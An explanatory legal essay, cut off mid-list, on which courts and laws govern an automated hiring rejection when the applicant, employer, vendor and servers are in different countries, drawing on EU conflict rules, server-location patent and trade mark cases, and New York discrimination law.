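# Where an AI Decision Happens in Law When Applicants, Models and Agents Are in Different Places

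## The places involved in one automated decision

Private international law, also called conflict of laws, is the body of rules each country uses for private disputes with links to more than one country. In the United States, "conflict of laws" also covers disputes with links to more than one state. The rules depend heavily on location, such as where a person lives, where a thing is or where an event took place. They are hard to apply to automated decisions, in which software makes the choice or does most of the work leading to it, because the people, companies and machines involved in a single decision may be in four or five places, each of which may have its own rule for it.

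In one hiring example, an employer in Ohio advertises a fully remote job and assigns it to its New York City office. A vendor run from California supplies the screening software, whose model runs on servers in Virginia. Of the 1,000 applicants, 300 live in New York City, 100 in California, 550 elsewhere in the United States and 50 in Portugal. Inês, who lives in Lisbon, applies and receives a rejection within minutes.

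### The decision chain

A decision chain consists of the people, companies and machines that contribute to one automated decision, along with the place of each. Inês's chain has six steps, one of which may not have happened.

1. Application, in Lisbon. Inês fills in a form on the employer's careers page and uploads her CV.
2. Transfer, from Portugal to Virginia. The careers page passes her data to the vendor's system.
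3. Scoring, in Virginia. The model gives her a number. The vendor's engineers built and tuned the model in California, and the employer's staff entered the requirements for the job in Ohio.
4. Ranking, in Virginia. The software places her score among those of the people who have applied so far and compares it with a cut-off that the employer chose in Ohio.
5. Human review, if any, in Ohio. A recruiter there can open the file before the answer goes out. The speed of the rejection suggests that nobody did, though it does not prove it.
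6. Rejection, from Virginia to Lisbon. The vendor's system sends an email in the Ohio employer's name, about a job that belongs to the New York office.

If a recruiter in Ohio really weighed Inês's application, that review would add a place to the chain and might also mean the decision was not solely automated. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, has special rules for solely automated decisions, meaning those with legal or similarly significant effects and no meaningful human involvement.

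Wrongs could span several countries before software existed. *Jurisdiction of States* (Oxman, 2007) describes a fraudster in one country who persuades residents of a second to send their money to a third. The country where the fraud began and the country where it was completed may each treat the offence as committed on its own territory. The hiring chain also spans several countries, but it has more steps.

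Inês's rejection is also easier to locate than some other digital dealings. The Law Commission reviews the law of England and Wales. Its 2024 paper on crypto-tokens and electronic trade documents, *Digital assets and ETDs in private international law*, raises its most serious doubts about ledgers that thousands of computers keep jointly with nobody in charge. An asset on such a ledger is arguably everywhere and nowhere. The rejection has an employer and a vendor behind it, both with names and addresses, and the difficulty is that it has too many plausible locations.

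### Court, law and enforcement

"Jurisdiction" refers to several different powers, and people arguing about where a decision happened often switch from one to another. The Law Commission separates three questions, and Inês's case raises all of them.

- Which court may hear the case? If Inês sues in Lisbon, the court there must decide whether it has power over a company in Ohio.
- Which law applies? A judge in New York who takes her case might have to choose among rules from New York, Ohio, California and Portugal.
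- Who can enforce the result? If the Lisbon court awards her damages and the employer owns nothing in Portugal, she will need a court in Ohio to make it pay.

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. Courts in civil cases often apply foreign law, so a New York judge could in principle hear the claim and decide it under Portuguese law. A statute can also cover a company over which the local courts lack jurisdiction. A lawyer at Baker McKenzie (2025), writing for the American Bar Association, points out that many California privacy laws cover companies in other states and countries, but California's courts may hear a case against such a company only if it has targeted consumers in California, and nationwide advertising is not enough.

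Courts choose among several countries' laws mostly in private claims, like the one Inês might bring herself. As Oxman notes, they rarely apply another country's criminal, administrative or tax law. A data-protection authority in Portugal therefore has a case against the Ohio employer only if its own law, including EU law, covers that employer.

Which court hears a case also affects whether the judgment can be enforced abroad. Most courts asked to enforce a foreign judgment first examine the basis on which the foreign court took the case, and the Law Commission warns that they may well refuse if they find that basis improper. If a Lisbon court took Inês's claim on a weak connection, she could end up with a judgment that no court in Ohio would enforce.

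### Making law for events abroad

A country's power to make rules about events abroad is far wider than its power to act there. The classic authority is the *Lotus* case of 1927, which arose from a collision on the high seas between a French ship and a Turkish one. Turkey prosecuted an officer of the French ship, and France objected. The Permanent Court of International Justice found no rule of international law against the prosecution, because the harm had occurred on the Turkish ship, which counted for this purpose as Turkish territory. Under what lawyers now call the effects doctrine, a country may apply its law to a person who acts elsewhere if the injury falls within its borders. The court was stricter about enforcement and held that no country may exercise its power on another's territory unless a treaty or custom permits it.

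The difference exists because legislation alone leaves the other country's authority in place. If Portugal passed a law on hiring software that covered employers in Ohio, nothing in Ohio would change until somebody tried to apply it. A Portuguese official who seized the employer's records in Ohio would be governing there without consent. The distinction is not sharp, however. Oxman observes that merely passing a statute or delivering a summons can draw a diplomatic protest, because it carries an implied threat of enforcement.

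The reach of a country's power to legislate is disputed. The American Law Institute, a private body whose "restatements" summarise American law for judges, says in its restatement of foreign relations law that customary international law requires a "genuine connection" between a country and whatever it regulates. A link to the country's territory is usually enough. Ryngaert (2021), in *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction*, considers this too loose because some territorial links are very thin. He asks whether a payment between foreigners is genuinely connected to the United States merely because the dollars clear through a bank account there. One could ask the same about an application sent from Lisbon through a server in Virginia.

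The Baker McKenzie lawyer takes the blunter view that countries have accepted no meaningful geographical limit on their power to legislate, and that the usual test of a "substantial effect" at home restrains them little. This is probably the better description of how they behave online. The *Lotus* case concerned a physical collision, but Oxman places most of the controversy over the effects doctrine in economic activity and the spread of information, where one act can affect many countries at once. A rejection email can do the same. Overlapping laws are therefore normal, and whether a particular law matters to the Ohio employer depends a good deal on who can enforce it.

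Within the United States, by contrast, the federal constitution limits what each state may impose on businesses elsewhere and requires each state to give "full faith and credit" to the judgments of the others. Ohio must therefore recognize a New York judgment against the employer in a way that it need not recognize a Portuguese one. A foreign judgment can be enforced only if the state where the money is allows it. California has a statute under which its courts enforce foreign awards of money but not foreign injunctions. Inês might use that statute to collect damages from the vendor, but not to enforce a Portuguese order that the vendor change its software.

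### Connecting factors

A connecting factor is a fact that ties a case to a place's law or courts. According to the Law Commission, the traditional connecting factors are the location of an object, event or person. The hiring example has at least six possible connecting factors, which apply differently to the 1,000 applicants.

| Connecting factor | Where it leads | Effect on the 1,000 applicants |
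|---|---|---|
| Server | Virginia | One place for all |
| Vendor | California | One place for all |
| Employer | Ohio | One place for all |
| Job | New York City, by the employer's assignment | One place for all |
| Applicant | Each applicant's home | 300 in New York City, 100 in California, 50 in Portugal, 550 elsewhere in the United States |
| Place of effect | Where the applicant feels the loss, or where the job would have been | One place or many, depending on the reading |

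The facts on the companies' side put the whole pool of applicants under one law, which an employer can find out in advance and follow. But the companies also choose most of those facts. *The Private International Law Dimension of the GDPR* (Gondolo, 2026) starts from how easily anyone can handle data online from a country with favourable rules. The server's location is the easiest of these facts to change. The Law Commission suggests that one can usually locate a file in the cloud through the company that stores it, which makes the position of the machine less important. Even the job's location depends partly on paperwork, since the successful candidate could work from home in Ohio and still belong to the New York office.

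If the applicant's home determines which law applies, the employer loses that control. The same model and cut-off then come under different laws for different people, and the employer may have to learn the rules of every place from which somebody applies. *Conceptualizing Choice of Law*, an essay on American practice, describes a general tension between giving answers that suit the policies behind the laws and the expectations of the parties, and keeping the system simple, uniform and predictable. A good system should do both. Always choosing the state whose name comes first in the alphabet would be predictable, but it would be unacceptable because it ignores those policies and expectations.

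The purpose of a rule can help narrow the list. In the same essay, the part of injury law that deters bad conduct concerns the place where people act or cause harm, while the part that compensates victims concerns where the victims are from. For a rule against careless screening in hiring, the relevant place might be Ohio or California, where people set up the software. For a rule that compensates rejected applicants, it might be Lisbon. Many statutes have both purposes, so this method does not always identify a single place.

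Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, compile a similar list. They want developers to build AI systems that comply with the law, so they have to ask whose law applies. Their candidates are the place where the system operates and the locations of its servers, of its developer, deployer or user, and of the people its actions affect or are likely to affect. The list understandably omits the place of the job, since it covers AI in general, but particular fields add their own connecting factors.

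Kolt and colleagues also ask whether legislators, courts, developers or users should make the choice. They expect that in practice an AI system will have to work out the relevant place for each decision, perhaps from location data, information about the user or deployer, and contract terms. For Inês, those sources could well point to different places. Her internet connection would indicate Lisbon, the customer account Ohio, and the software contract whichever state the two companies had picked.

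No treaty settles where an AI decision happens in law. The Hague Conference on Private International Law (HCCH) is the intergovernmental body that drafts treaties in this field. Its 2026 report, *Private International Law Aspects of the Digital Economy*, lists the location of parties and the choice of connecting factors among the open questions in automated contracting. HCCH staff propose to keep monitoring developments in AI for now.

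### Territorial scope and choice of law

Connecting factors appear in two kinds of rule. The first is a provision that sets a statute's own territorial scope. California's law on website privacy policies covers operators anywhere if they collect personal information online from consumers who live in California, while California's limit on tracking devices covers only a "person or entity in this state". Such provisions determine whether the statute covers a case, but not how any other law applies.

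General conflict-of-laws rules begin with the dispute instead. The Law Commission gives the example of the rule that a court should apply "the law of the place where the damage occurred". Under such a rule, a judge may apply local or foreign law. The theory is that each legal issue naturally belongs to one legal system. Scholars call these general rules multilateral and scope provisions unilateral.

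Scope provisions can overlap because each legislature writes its own. Article 3 of the GDPR, for example, covers a controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to process personal data, if the processing belongs to the activities of an establishment in the EU. It also covers controllers outside the EU that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. Neither test depends on where the servers are. Gondolo shows how one stream of data can fall at once under the GDPR, the law of the controller's own country and the law of the country where a contractor processes the data.

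There can also be gaps. Article 79 of the GDPR lets people sue where the controller has an establishment in the EU or where they habitually live in the EU. If a company with no European establishment targeted an American who was in Lisbon for a short stay, the American would have rights under Article 3 but, on Gondolo's reading, no court under Article 79 in which to assert them. Inês lives in Lisbon, so she would not face this gap if the regulation covered her case.

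Most statutes do not specify their territorial reach. Buxbaum (2017), in *Determining the Territorial Scope of State Law in Interstate and International Conflicts*, separates the question of scope, whether a law covers the event, from the question of priority, which of several competing laws should prevail. When a federal statute does not specify its scope, American courts presume that Congress meant it to apply only within the United States. This presumption is of limited help with a decision chain, because a court must still decide whether a rejection that a machine generated in Virginia and a person read in Lisbon happened in the United States or abroad.

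American lawyers also disagree about how the two kinds of rule fit together. Suppose the employer and the vendor agree in their contract to use one state's law, and one of that state's statutes covers only people within the state. Carlos Vázquez sets out the competing positions in EAPIL's *Vazquez on Extraterritoriality as Choice of Law* (2020). The American Law Institute's second restatement of conflict of laws treats the geographic limit as a choice-of-law rule, which courts ordinarily disregard once the contract has selected that state's law, so the statute could govern a company outside the state. The draft third restatement treats the limit like any other condition in a statute, such as one that confines a ban on vehicles to parks, so the statute would not cover that company regardless of the contract.

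Companies cannot use a choice-of-law clause in a contract to escape mandatory rules such as privacy law. European digital legislation contains many such rules, along with its own provisions on their scope. *Grundstrukturen des Kollisionsrechts der Digitalisierung* (Segger-Piening, 2026), a study of five EU laws including the GDPR and the AI Act, finds that these provisions hardly fit the existing system of private international law. They undermine the old aim that a dispute should have the same outcome whichever court hears it. A judge in Lisbon would have to apply the GDPR to Inês's rejection if Article 3 covered it, while a judge in New York would start from New York's own conflict-of-laws rules and might never apply the GDPR.

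## How courts locate a computer system whose servers are abroad

Courts have usually given little weight to a server's location, an issue they have considered for more than twenty years, mainly in patent and trade mark disputes. The simplest rule would place an automated decision where the computer runs. Under that rule, Inês's rejection happened in Virginia, where the vendor's model scored and ranked her. None of the four disputes below concerned hiring, but each involved a system with machines abroad or in an unknown place.

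### An advertiser in Germany and a server somewhere

The most direct ruling on servers by the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, is *Wintersteiger AG v Products 4U Sondermaschinenbau GmbH* (2012), a trade-mark case. Wintersteiger, an Austrian company, makes tools for servicing skis and owns the Austrian trade mark "Wintersteiger". Products 4U, a German company, sold accessories for those tools without Wintersteiger's authorisation. In December 2008 Products 4U reserved the keyword "Wintersteiger" on google.de, so people who searched for the name there also saw its advertisement. It bought no such advertisement on google.at. Wintersteiger asked the Austrian courts for an injunction, and Products 4U objected that google.de was for German customers and that the Austrian courts had no jurisdiction.

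Under EU rules, a claimant in a tort case (one about a civil wrong outside contract) may sue a person from another member state in the courts for "the place where the harmful event occurred or may occur". The Court of Justice reads this phrase as covering both the place of the damage and the place of the event that caused it, and the claimant may choose between them. The damage was easy to place in Austria, because an Austrian trade mark gives protection only there and Austrian judges are best able to say whether someone has infringed it.

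The causing event was harder to identify. Products 4U had chosen the keyword and written the advertisement, and Google's system then displayed it automatically whenever somebody typed the word. The court held that the event was the advertiser's activation of the display process, which ran "according to pre-defined parameters", rather than the display itself. It relied on its earlier finding that the advertiser, not the search company, uses the keyword in the course of trade.

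The court accepted that the process started on a Google server. But rules on jurisdiction have to let people foresee where they can sue and be sued, and a server's location is too uncertain for that. Both sides can identify the advertiser's place of establishment, and the evidence is likely to be there. Wintersteiger could therefore sue in Austria or in Germany.

This is the closest of the four cases to an automated decision about a person. The Ohio employer also fixed parameters in advance, including the cut-off score, and the software applied them to each applicant. By the same reasoning, the event that caused Inês's rejection was the employer's decision in Ohio to start screening. The comparison is weaker if the vendor contributed more than Google did. Google's system matched a word that the advertiser had picked, whereas engineers in California built and tuned the model that scored Inês,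 so she could argue that the harmful event was partly their doing.

The ruling also covered only jurisdiction. The Court of Justice left it to the national court to decide whether an advertisement on a German website infringed an Austrian mark, so Wintersteiger could have won on jurisdiction and still lost the case.

### Patented systems with a part abroad

A patent gives its owner exclusive rights over an invention within one country. If the invention is a network of machines, a competitor might try to avoid infringement by putting one of them abroad. Courts in the United States, England and Japan have each dealt with a company that had part of such a network abroad.

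The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit decided the American case, *NTP, Inc. v. Research in Motion, Ltd.*, in 2005. NTP owned patents on delivering email to mobile devices by radio. A jury found that the BlackBerry system of Research In Motion (RIM) infringed them, and the trial court awarded NTP about $53.7 million. RIM appealed, partly because its Relay, which connected email systems to the wireless network, was in Canada. The American statute covers anyone who uses a patented invention "within the United States", and RIM argued that this required the whole system to be there.

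The Federal Circuit started from a 1976 decision about a radio navigation system that the United States government ran with one transmitting station in Norway. The judges in that case had reasoned that a navigator uses the station wherever he receives its signals. The Federal Circuit concluded that a person uses a system where the whole system goes into service, meaning where someone controls it and benefits from it. RIM called the Relay the "control point" of its network, but the court found that the relevant control belonged to the customers, who sent and received messages on handhelds in the United States.

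The same court later explained what it had meant by control. According to IPWatchdog (2011), a website on patent law, the court held in *Centillion v. Qwest* that a user does not need physical or direct control over each part of a system, only the ability to put the whole system into service.

Some of NTP's patent claims covered a method instead of a system, and RIM won on these. A method is a series of steps, and using it means performing every one. The court held that nobody uses a method within the United States unless each step takes place there. The methods at issue included a step that only the Relay performed, so RIM's customers could not infringe those claims. Both kinds of claim involved the same handhelds, messages and Relay, so the outcome depended on how the patent's drafters had described the invention. The judges do not seem to have found this point easy. After receiving briefs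 from several outside parties, including the Canadian government, they withdrew a December 2004 opinion to revise this part of it.

The England and Wales Court of Appeal had faced a similar argument in *Menashe Business Mercantile Ltd. & Anor v William Hill Organization Ltd* (2002). Julian Menashe held a patent on a casino system in which players' computers connect to a distant host computer. The bookmaker William Hill supplied British customers with a program, usually on a CD, that turned a home computer into a terminal for its gaming system, whose host was in Antigua or Curaçao. British law forbids supplying people in the United Kingdom with an essential means of putting a patented invention "into effect in the United Kingdom". William Hill argued that its customers could not put the invention into effect there because a necessary part of it, the host computer, was in the Caribbean.

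The trial judge rejected this defence because the system had its effect in the United Kingdom. Lord Justice Aldous, who gave the main judgment on appeal, agreed with the result but not the reason. He said that an "effect" could be economic, physical or perhaps even emotional, whereas the statute was about putting the invention into operation. He therefore asked who uses the system and where. The user is the person placing the bet, who sits at a terminal in the United Kingdom and does not care where the host computer is. He held that this person in substance uses the host computer, as well as the terminal, in the United Kingdom.

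The ruling settled only the preliminary question of whether the host's location was a defence to an otherwise good claim, and it did not make every foreign server irrelevant. Mondaq's *Infringement by overseas servers revisited* counts three British judgments on the subject, including this one, of which two favoured the patent owner.

The most recent of these rulings came from Japan on 3 March 2025, when Dwango, which runs the video site Niconico, won two cases against FC2, a video company incorporated in Nevada. Both companies show viewers' comments on screen while a video plays, and Dwango has patents on ways of arranging the comments so they stay readable. When a user in Japan opened one of FC2's video pages, a server in the United States sent a program to the user's computer, and the computer then arranged the comments and the video.

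The Supreme Court of Japan's *Case seeking injunction against patent infringement, etc* (2025) concerned patents on the program and on the device it creates. FC2 argued that it had sent the program from abroad, where a Japanese patent has no force. A second judgment by the court, with the same date and title, concerned a patent on the whole system of servers and terminals. The issue was whether FC2 had "produced" the system in Japan even though the server that supplied the comments was abroad.

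The court agreed that a Japanese patent is effective only in Japan. But it reasoned that information now crosses borders so easily that the patent statute would fail its purpose if a foreign server always defeated a claim. It said judges should view the conduct as a whole and decide whether it takes place "substantially within the territory of Japan". The conduct in both cases met this test, because the process started automatically when a user in Japan opened the page, and the benefit of the invention appeared on that user's screen. The servers' location had no special significance for that benefit, and nothing suggested that FC2's conduct had no economic impact on Dwango.

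This test is looser than the American one for methods, since part of the conduct may take place abroad. It is also harder to apply in advance because the court did not rank the facts it relied on, so a company cannot easily tell which ones it would have to change to fall outside the patent.

The Japan Times (2025) reported that the decisions left in place orders that FC2 stop infringing and pay damages of ¥100 million in one case and ¥11 million in the other. FC2 is based in Las Vegas, and if it kept its money there, Dwango might need an American court to collect the damages. In the case about the program, Dwango had also sued FC2's Japanese service agent, which gave it one defendant that Japanese courts could reach directly.

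### Why patent reasoning transfers only in part

In the patent cases, one person in one place operated the system and benefited from it. A BlackBerry owner in New York, for example, both sends a message and wants it to arrive. In hiring, the employer operates the software and benefits from it, while the applicant supplies the data and bears the consequences. The American test of control and benefit would therefore place the use of the screening software in Ohio, where the employer's staff set the requirements and the cut-off. Lord Justice Aldous's approach would most likely give the same result, because the employer is the user.

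The outcome under the Japanese test is less certain. Inês's application starts the process automatically, and a result appears on her screen in Lisbon. But the software's useful product is the ranked list, which it produces for the employer.

Patent law is also mainly about conduct. In the BlackBerry case, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit relied on the principle that infringement takes place where somebody commits the offending act, not where the patent owner feels the injury. Many laws about decisions on people exist because those decisions can injure them, so under those laws there is more reason to consider where the person is.

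The Court of Justice drew a related distinction between trade marks and personality rights, such as the right to a reputation, in *Wintersteiger*. A national trade mark generally gives no protection outside its own country, whereas every member state protects personality rights. The court had already held that when online content infringes someone's personality rights, that person may sue for the entire damage in the member state where the centre of their interests lies, but it declined to extend that rule to trade marks. The rule on personality rights may be the better model for a decision about a person.

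The American rule on methods would be especially awkward to apply to an automated decision, which resembles a method more than a machine because it is a chain of steps. If every step had to take place in the same country, Inês's rejection would have happened nowhere. William Hill conceded a similar gap, since on its argument nobody would have infringed the casino patent in any country. Its lawyers answered that Menashe could have drafted his patent differently, for example by claiming the terminal separately, but a job applicant has no comparable document to draft.

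The part of this reasoning that applies to AI decisions is that a company should not escape a law simply by moving a machine. The gambler did not care whether the host was in Antigua, and Inês has no more reason to care whether the model runs in Virginia. But once a court disregards the server's location, the patent cases give it little help in choosing between Ohio, New York and Lisbon.

### Equipment and places of business

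The law of international contracts has a written rule about servers. It appears in Article 6 of UNCITRAL's *United Nations Convention on the Use of Electronic Communications in International Contracts* (2007), a treaty from the United Nations body that drafts texts on commercial law. The article determines where each party to a contract is:

- A party's place of business is presumptively the one it has indicated, unless another party shows that it has no place of business there.
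- If a party has several places of business and has indicated none, the one with the closest relationship to the contract counts.
- For an individual without a place of business, the relevant place is the person's habitual residence.
- A location is not a place of business "merely because" it houses the equipment that supports a party's information system, or because other parties can access the system there.
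- A domain name or email address connected to a country does not by itself create a presumption that the party's place of business is there.

Because of the word "merely", a data centre could still qualify as a place of business on other grounds. The treaty defines a place of business as a lasting establishment from which a party pursues an economic activity, and a data centre where the company also employs people to deal with customers could meet that definition.

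Article 10 treats an electronic message as sent from the sender's place of business and received at the recipient's, even if the computers are elsewhere. Under Article 12, a contract is not invalid solely because automated systems made it without human review. If these rules governed Inês's messages, her application would have arrived in Ohio or New York and the rejection in Lisbon, and neither would have been sent from or received in Virginia.

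The UN treaty on electronic communications almost certainly does not govern Inês's case, because it covers communications about forming or performing a contract, and she never got one. It also has no general rule on which court should hear a dispute or which law should apply. Few countries have joined it. Iran became the twenty-first party in October 2025, according to UNCITRAL's *Iran ratifies the United Nations Convention on the Use of Electronic Communications* (2025), and neither Portugal nor the United States is on UNCITRAL's list of parties. The treaty is more useful as a sign that governments could agree on disregarding the location of equipment and on what to use instead.

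### Inês under the EU rules for civil wrongs

If Inês brought a tort claim in Europe, the EU's Brussels I Recast regulation would determine which court could hear it, and its Rome II regulation would determine which law the court applied.

Article 7(2) of Brussels I Recast replaced the provision interpreted in *Wintersteiger* and keeps the same phrase about the harmful event. It applies only to defendants domiciled in a member state, which excludes both the Ohio employer and the California vendor. Unless the separate rules for employment contracts apply, a Lisbon court would generally have to use Portugal's own law to decide whether it has jurisdiction over them.

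If the employer were in Dublin instead, Inês could sue in Ireland, because defendants can always be sued at home. If the employer had decided in Ireland to start the screening, the causing event would probably be located there too. She could also sue in Lisbon, but only if the damage had occurred in Portugal. If a judge placed the damage in New York, where the job was, Article 7(2) would give her no additional court, because it covers only courts in member states.

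Under the mosaic approach, a victim of online harm may claim part of the compensation in each country where part of the harm occurred. The HCCH reports that an expert witness told the European Parliament this would be untenable for disputes in virtual worlds. He preferred a single court at the centre of the victim's interests. That rule would be convenient for Inês, whose life is in Lisbon.

Rome II gives claimants less choice. Under Article 4(1), the court applies the law of the country where the damage occurs, regardless of where the defendant acted. *Forward to the Past* (von Hein, 2022) defends this as a fair balance because people who act across borders can usually anticipate causing harm abroad, and victims can rely on the standards of the place where they exposed themselves or their property to risk. Some national systems, including the German and Italian, had favoured the claimant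 by also recognising the place of the act, but Rome II does not adopt that approach as a general principle.

The article has two exceptions. If both sides habitually live in the same country, that country's law applies. A court may also choose the law of another country that has a "manifestly closer" connection with the wrong, for example through an existing contract between the parties. The chosen law does not have to be European, so a Lisbon judge could apply New York law.

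Inês's possible claims need to be considered separately. If she claims that the companies violated her privacy, Rome II does not apply, because it excludes violations of privacy and personality rights. Portugal's own choice-of-law rules would determine which law applies, subject to the territorial scope of the GDPR. This is a large exclusion for automated decisions, because many of them depend on personal data.

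If Inês complains that careless screening cost her the job, Article 4 of Rome II could apply, and the parties would disagree about where the damage occurred. Inês would say Lisbon, where she lives, received the rejection and went without the salary. The employer would say New York, where the job was. It could add that Article 4 disregards indirect consequences, and that her missing salary in Lisbon is only a consequence of losing the post in New York. The employer has the better textual argument if the lost post is the whole injury, but Inês does if the injury is the unfair treatment itself, which reached her in Lisbon. A court might instead apply Rome II's separate rule for dealings before a contract, which generally leads to the law that would have governed the contract.

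### Proposals for special rules on AI

In October 2020 the European Parliament adopted a resolution proposing a regulation on civil liability for AI, which included two conflict-of-laws rules written specifically for AI. One defined the territorial scope of a new strict liability regime (liability without proof of fault) for high-risk systems. The other applied the law of the member state where the harm occurred to fault-based claims about lower-risk systems.

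There is a reasonable case for legislating. Rome II has not made European law on cross-border torts fully uniform, because older Hague conventions on traffic accidents and product liability still bind some member states. Von Hein explains that after an accident connected only with France and Germany, a French court applies the Hague traffic convention and a German court applies Rome II. A crash involving a driverless car could therefore come under different laws depending on where the victim sued. He also thinks that successful European rules on AI liability would improve the prospects of worldwide agreement. Another reason to legislate is that Rome II excludes privacy claims, which leaves many disputes about automated decisions to national rules that differ.

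Von Hein nevertheless considers the Parliament's draft "a regrettable step backwards" from Rome II, and the comparison supports him. Besides its two exceptions, Rome II lets the parties choose the law under certain conditions. The draft allows neither, because it refers only to the member state where the harm occurred. It also does not settle which law applies when the harm occurs outside the EU, as arguably happened to Inês.

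A special rule for AI would also need a definition of AI. *Issues of conflicting laws* (Henckel, 2023) describes how hard this was for the drafters of the EU AI Act, whose original definition was broad enough to include fairly traditional software. If AI had its own conflict rule, the law governing Inês's claim could depend on whether the vendor had used machine learning or a simple keyword filter, even though the harm to her would be the same.

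Later European proposals did not adopt the idea in that form. Henckel notes that the draft AI Act contained no liability rules and no appropriate provisions on private international law. The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw it. The case for fixing the general rules, above all the gap for privacy claims, is stronger because it would help people harmed by any kind of software.

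International work is at an early stage. In December 2024 the staff of the HCCH reported that their project on the digital economy had lower priority than their work on central bank digital currencies, digital tokens and carbon markets. The project consisted of monitoring developments and advising other organisations, including UNCITRAL, whose new model law on automated contracting covers questions such as whether an automated contract is valid and who is responsible for the system's output. The plan was for member states to decide in 2026 whether to go beyond monitoring if the staff identified a need in their next report. In that report, the staff proposed no such step for AI.

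## New York's test of where the job is

Two sets of New York rules could apply to Inês's rejection, and both depend mainly on where the job is. The state and city Human Rights Laws prohibit discrimination in employment. New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools and a notice to some applicants. Their tests for a job's location differ, so a fully remote job may count as a New York job under Local Law 144 but not under the Human Rights Laws.

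### A dismissal decided in New York

The test for the Human Rights Laws comes from the New York Court of Appeals' decision in *Hoffman v. Parade Publications* (2010). Howard Hoffman lived in Georgia and worked in the Atlanta office of Parade, a magazine publisher with headquarters in New York City. He handled accounts in ten states, none of them New York. In October 2007 Parade's president called him from New York to say that the Atlanta office would close and he would lose his job. Hoffman sued for age discrimination under both Human Rights Laws. He argued that they covered him because he attended quarterly meetings in New York City, and managers there ran his group and decided to dismiss him.

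The trial court dismissed the case and an appeals court revived it. The Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, then dismissed it for good. It held that people who live elsewhere can use the city's law only if they show that the discrimination had an impact in the city, and the state's law only if they show an impact in the state. Hoffman neither lived nor worked in New York, so he could not show an impact in either place.

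The court relied partly on the wording of the two laws, which refer to protecting "inhabitants" and people within the city or state. It also thought the place of the decision was a poor test, because anyone dismissed by a New York headquarters could then sue under New York law, wherever they had worked. A claim should not depend on something "as arbitrary as where the termination decision was made". The place of the decision could still be one factor among others.

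This objection is stronger for software than it was for Parade, whose president made his telephone call from one office. In Inês's case, the steps took place in Ohio, California and Virginia, and the companies could move any of them without changing the job.

Judge Jones dissented, pointing out that the impact rule appears nowhere in the text of either law and that one purpose of the laws is to curb discriminatory practices inside New York. Under the majority's rule, courts elsewhere have to deal with discrimination that managers commit in New York. California gives more weight than New York does to where the conduct occurs. *How Antidiscrimination Laws Apply to Employees Who Work Remotely* (Whitman, Small and colleagues, 2024) describes a federal ruling in New Jersey that let somebody who lived and worked in New Hampshire sue under New Jersey's law. The factors included where the decision-makers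 were and where they mainly made the decision.

### A job the applicant never got

*Hoffman* concerned a claimant who already had a job in Georgia. It left open how the law treats someone outside New York who applies for a job in New York and does not get it. The New York Court of Appeals addressed that situation in *Syeed v. Bloomberg L.P.*, decided on 14 March 2024.

Nafeesa Syeed, a South Asian-American woman, was a reporter in the Washington bureau of Bloomberg, the news and financial data company. In 2018 she applied for several positions in New York and asked repeatedly about a job there covering the United Nations. According to her complaint, the job went to a man with less education and less practical experience, and an editor told her that the company had decided not to make it a "diversity slot". She resigned, and was living in California when she sued for sex and race discrimination.

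A federal trial court dismissed her claims under the Human Rights Laws because she had never lived or worked in New York. Other judges of the same court had reached the opposite result in similar cases. The federal appeals court therefore asked the New York Court of Appeals to decide a question of state law: whether a nonresident satisfies the impact test if an employer's discrimination deprived her of a job based in New York City or State.

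The court answered yes, for people who "proactively sought an actual city- or state-based job opportunity". Hoffman had wanted to keep a job in Georgia, whereas Syeed had sought one in New York and felt the impact there because she could not work there. The court added that New York loses the contributions of people whom employers reject for discriminatory reasons, and that the legislators could not have meant to let New York employers discriminate freely against applicants from elsewhere. In *Syeed v. Bloomberg L.P.* (2024), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit then sent the case back to the trial court, where Syeed still had to prove the discrimination.

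Under the ruling, the injury occurs where the applicant would have worked, regardless of where she lives or where she learned of the rejection. Inês's employer would probably make the same argument in a European court to keep Portuguese law out of the case. In New York, the argument helps the applicant because it gives her a local law to rely on.

### Remote jobs attached to a New York office

Inês's job differs from Syeed's in that she could have done it from Lisbon. The difference matters because the Court of Appeals, in a footnote, took a New York-based job to mean one "that requires the employee to be physically present in New York", and it limited its analysis to such jobs.

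The footnote does not decide whether *Syeed* applies to somebody seeking a remote position based in New York, and lawyers disagree. Whitman and colleagues conclude that it does not. An article on JD Supra, a website where law firms publish commentary, suggests that such a person might still have protection. Although the concern about giving employers a licence to discriminate applies equally to remote jobs, Inês would probably lose, because the reasoning in the main text mostly favours the employer. A person who works from Lisbon does not lose a chance to work or live in New York.

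Lower courts have also been strict with remote workers. In *Pakniat v. Moor* (2021), a state appeals court rejected a claim by a woman who lived and worked in Montreal. She argued that the growth of remote work during the pandemic called for a broader reading of the laws. The judges expressed sympathy but considered *Hoffman* clear. In *Shiber v. Centerview Partners* (2022), a woman worked from her home in New Jersey for a New York City company and expected to go into the office once it reopened. The company dismissed her before that happened, and a federal judge held that her expectation was not enough. Proskauer's *Second Circuit Ruling Could "Impact" Discrimination Claims Brought by Remote Workers* (2024) explains that, six days after *Syeed*, a federal appeals court held that occasional remote work from inside New York does not satisfy the impact test either.

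A remote worker did better in *Roddey v. KPMG LLP*, decided in April 2025 by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York. The accounting firm KPMG hired Coretta Roddey for a job based in its New York office, but under its pandemic policy she started from her home in Georgia. Her offer letter required her to move to the New York City area by 27 March 2022. KPMG dismissed her in January 2022, and she sued for race discrimination. According to HR Dive, a trade publication, the judge applied *Syeed* and found an impact in New York because she would have had to work there in person once the policy ended. The result may differ from *Shiber* because Roddey had a written duty to move, or because *Syeed* has softened the test.

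The judge in *Roddey* also had to decide whether he had jurisdiction over seven KPMG employees whom Roddey had sued alongside the firm. None of them lived or worked in New York. For jurisdiction, he placed the original injury from her dismissal in Georgia, where she was doing her job, although the same dismissal had its impact in New York under the Human Rights Laws. He therefore dismissed the claims against the employees. KPMG itself did not contest jurisdiction.

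Roddey's reasoning would not help Inês, because nobody would have required her to come to New York. Her position under Local Law 144 is different.

### Tools, audits and notices

The New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) regulates "automated employment decision tools". These are systems based on machine learning, statistics or similar techniques that produce a score, classification or recommendation and "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring or promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began to enforce the law in July 2023. Under its rules, a tool meets the definition in any of three situations:

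- The employer relies on the tool's output alone.
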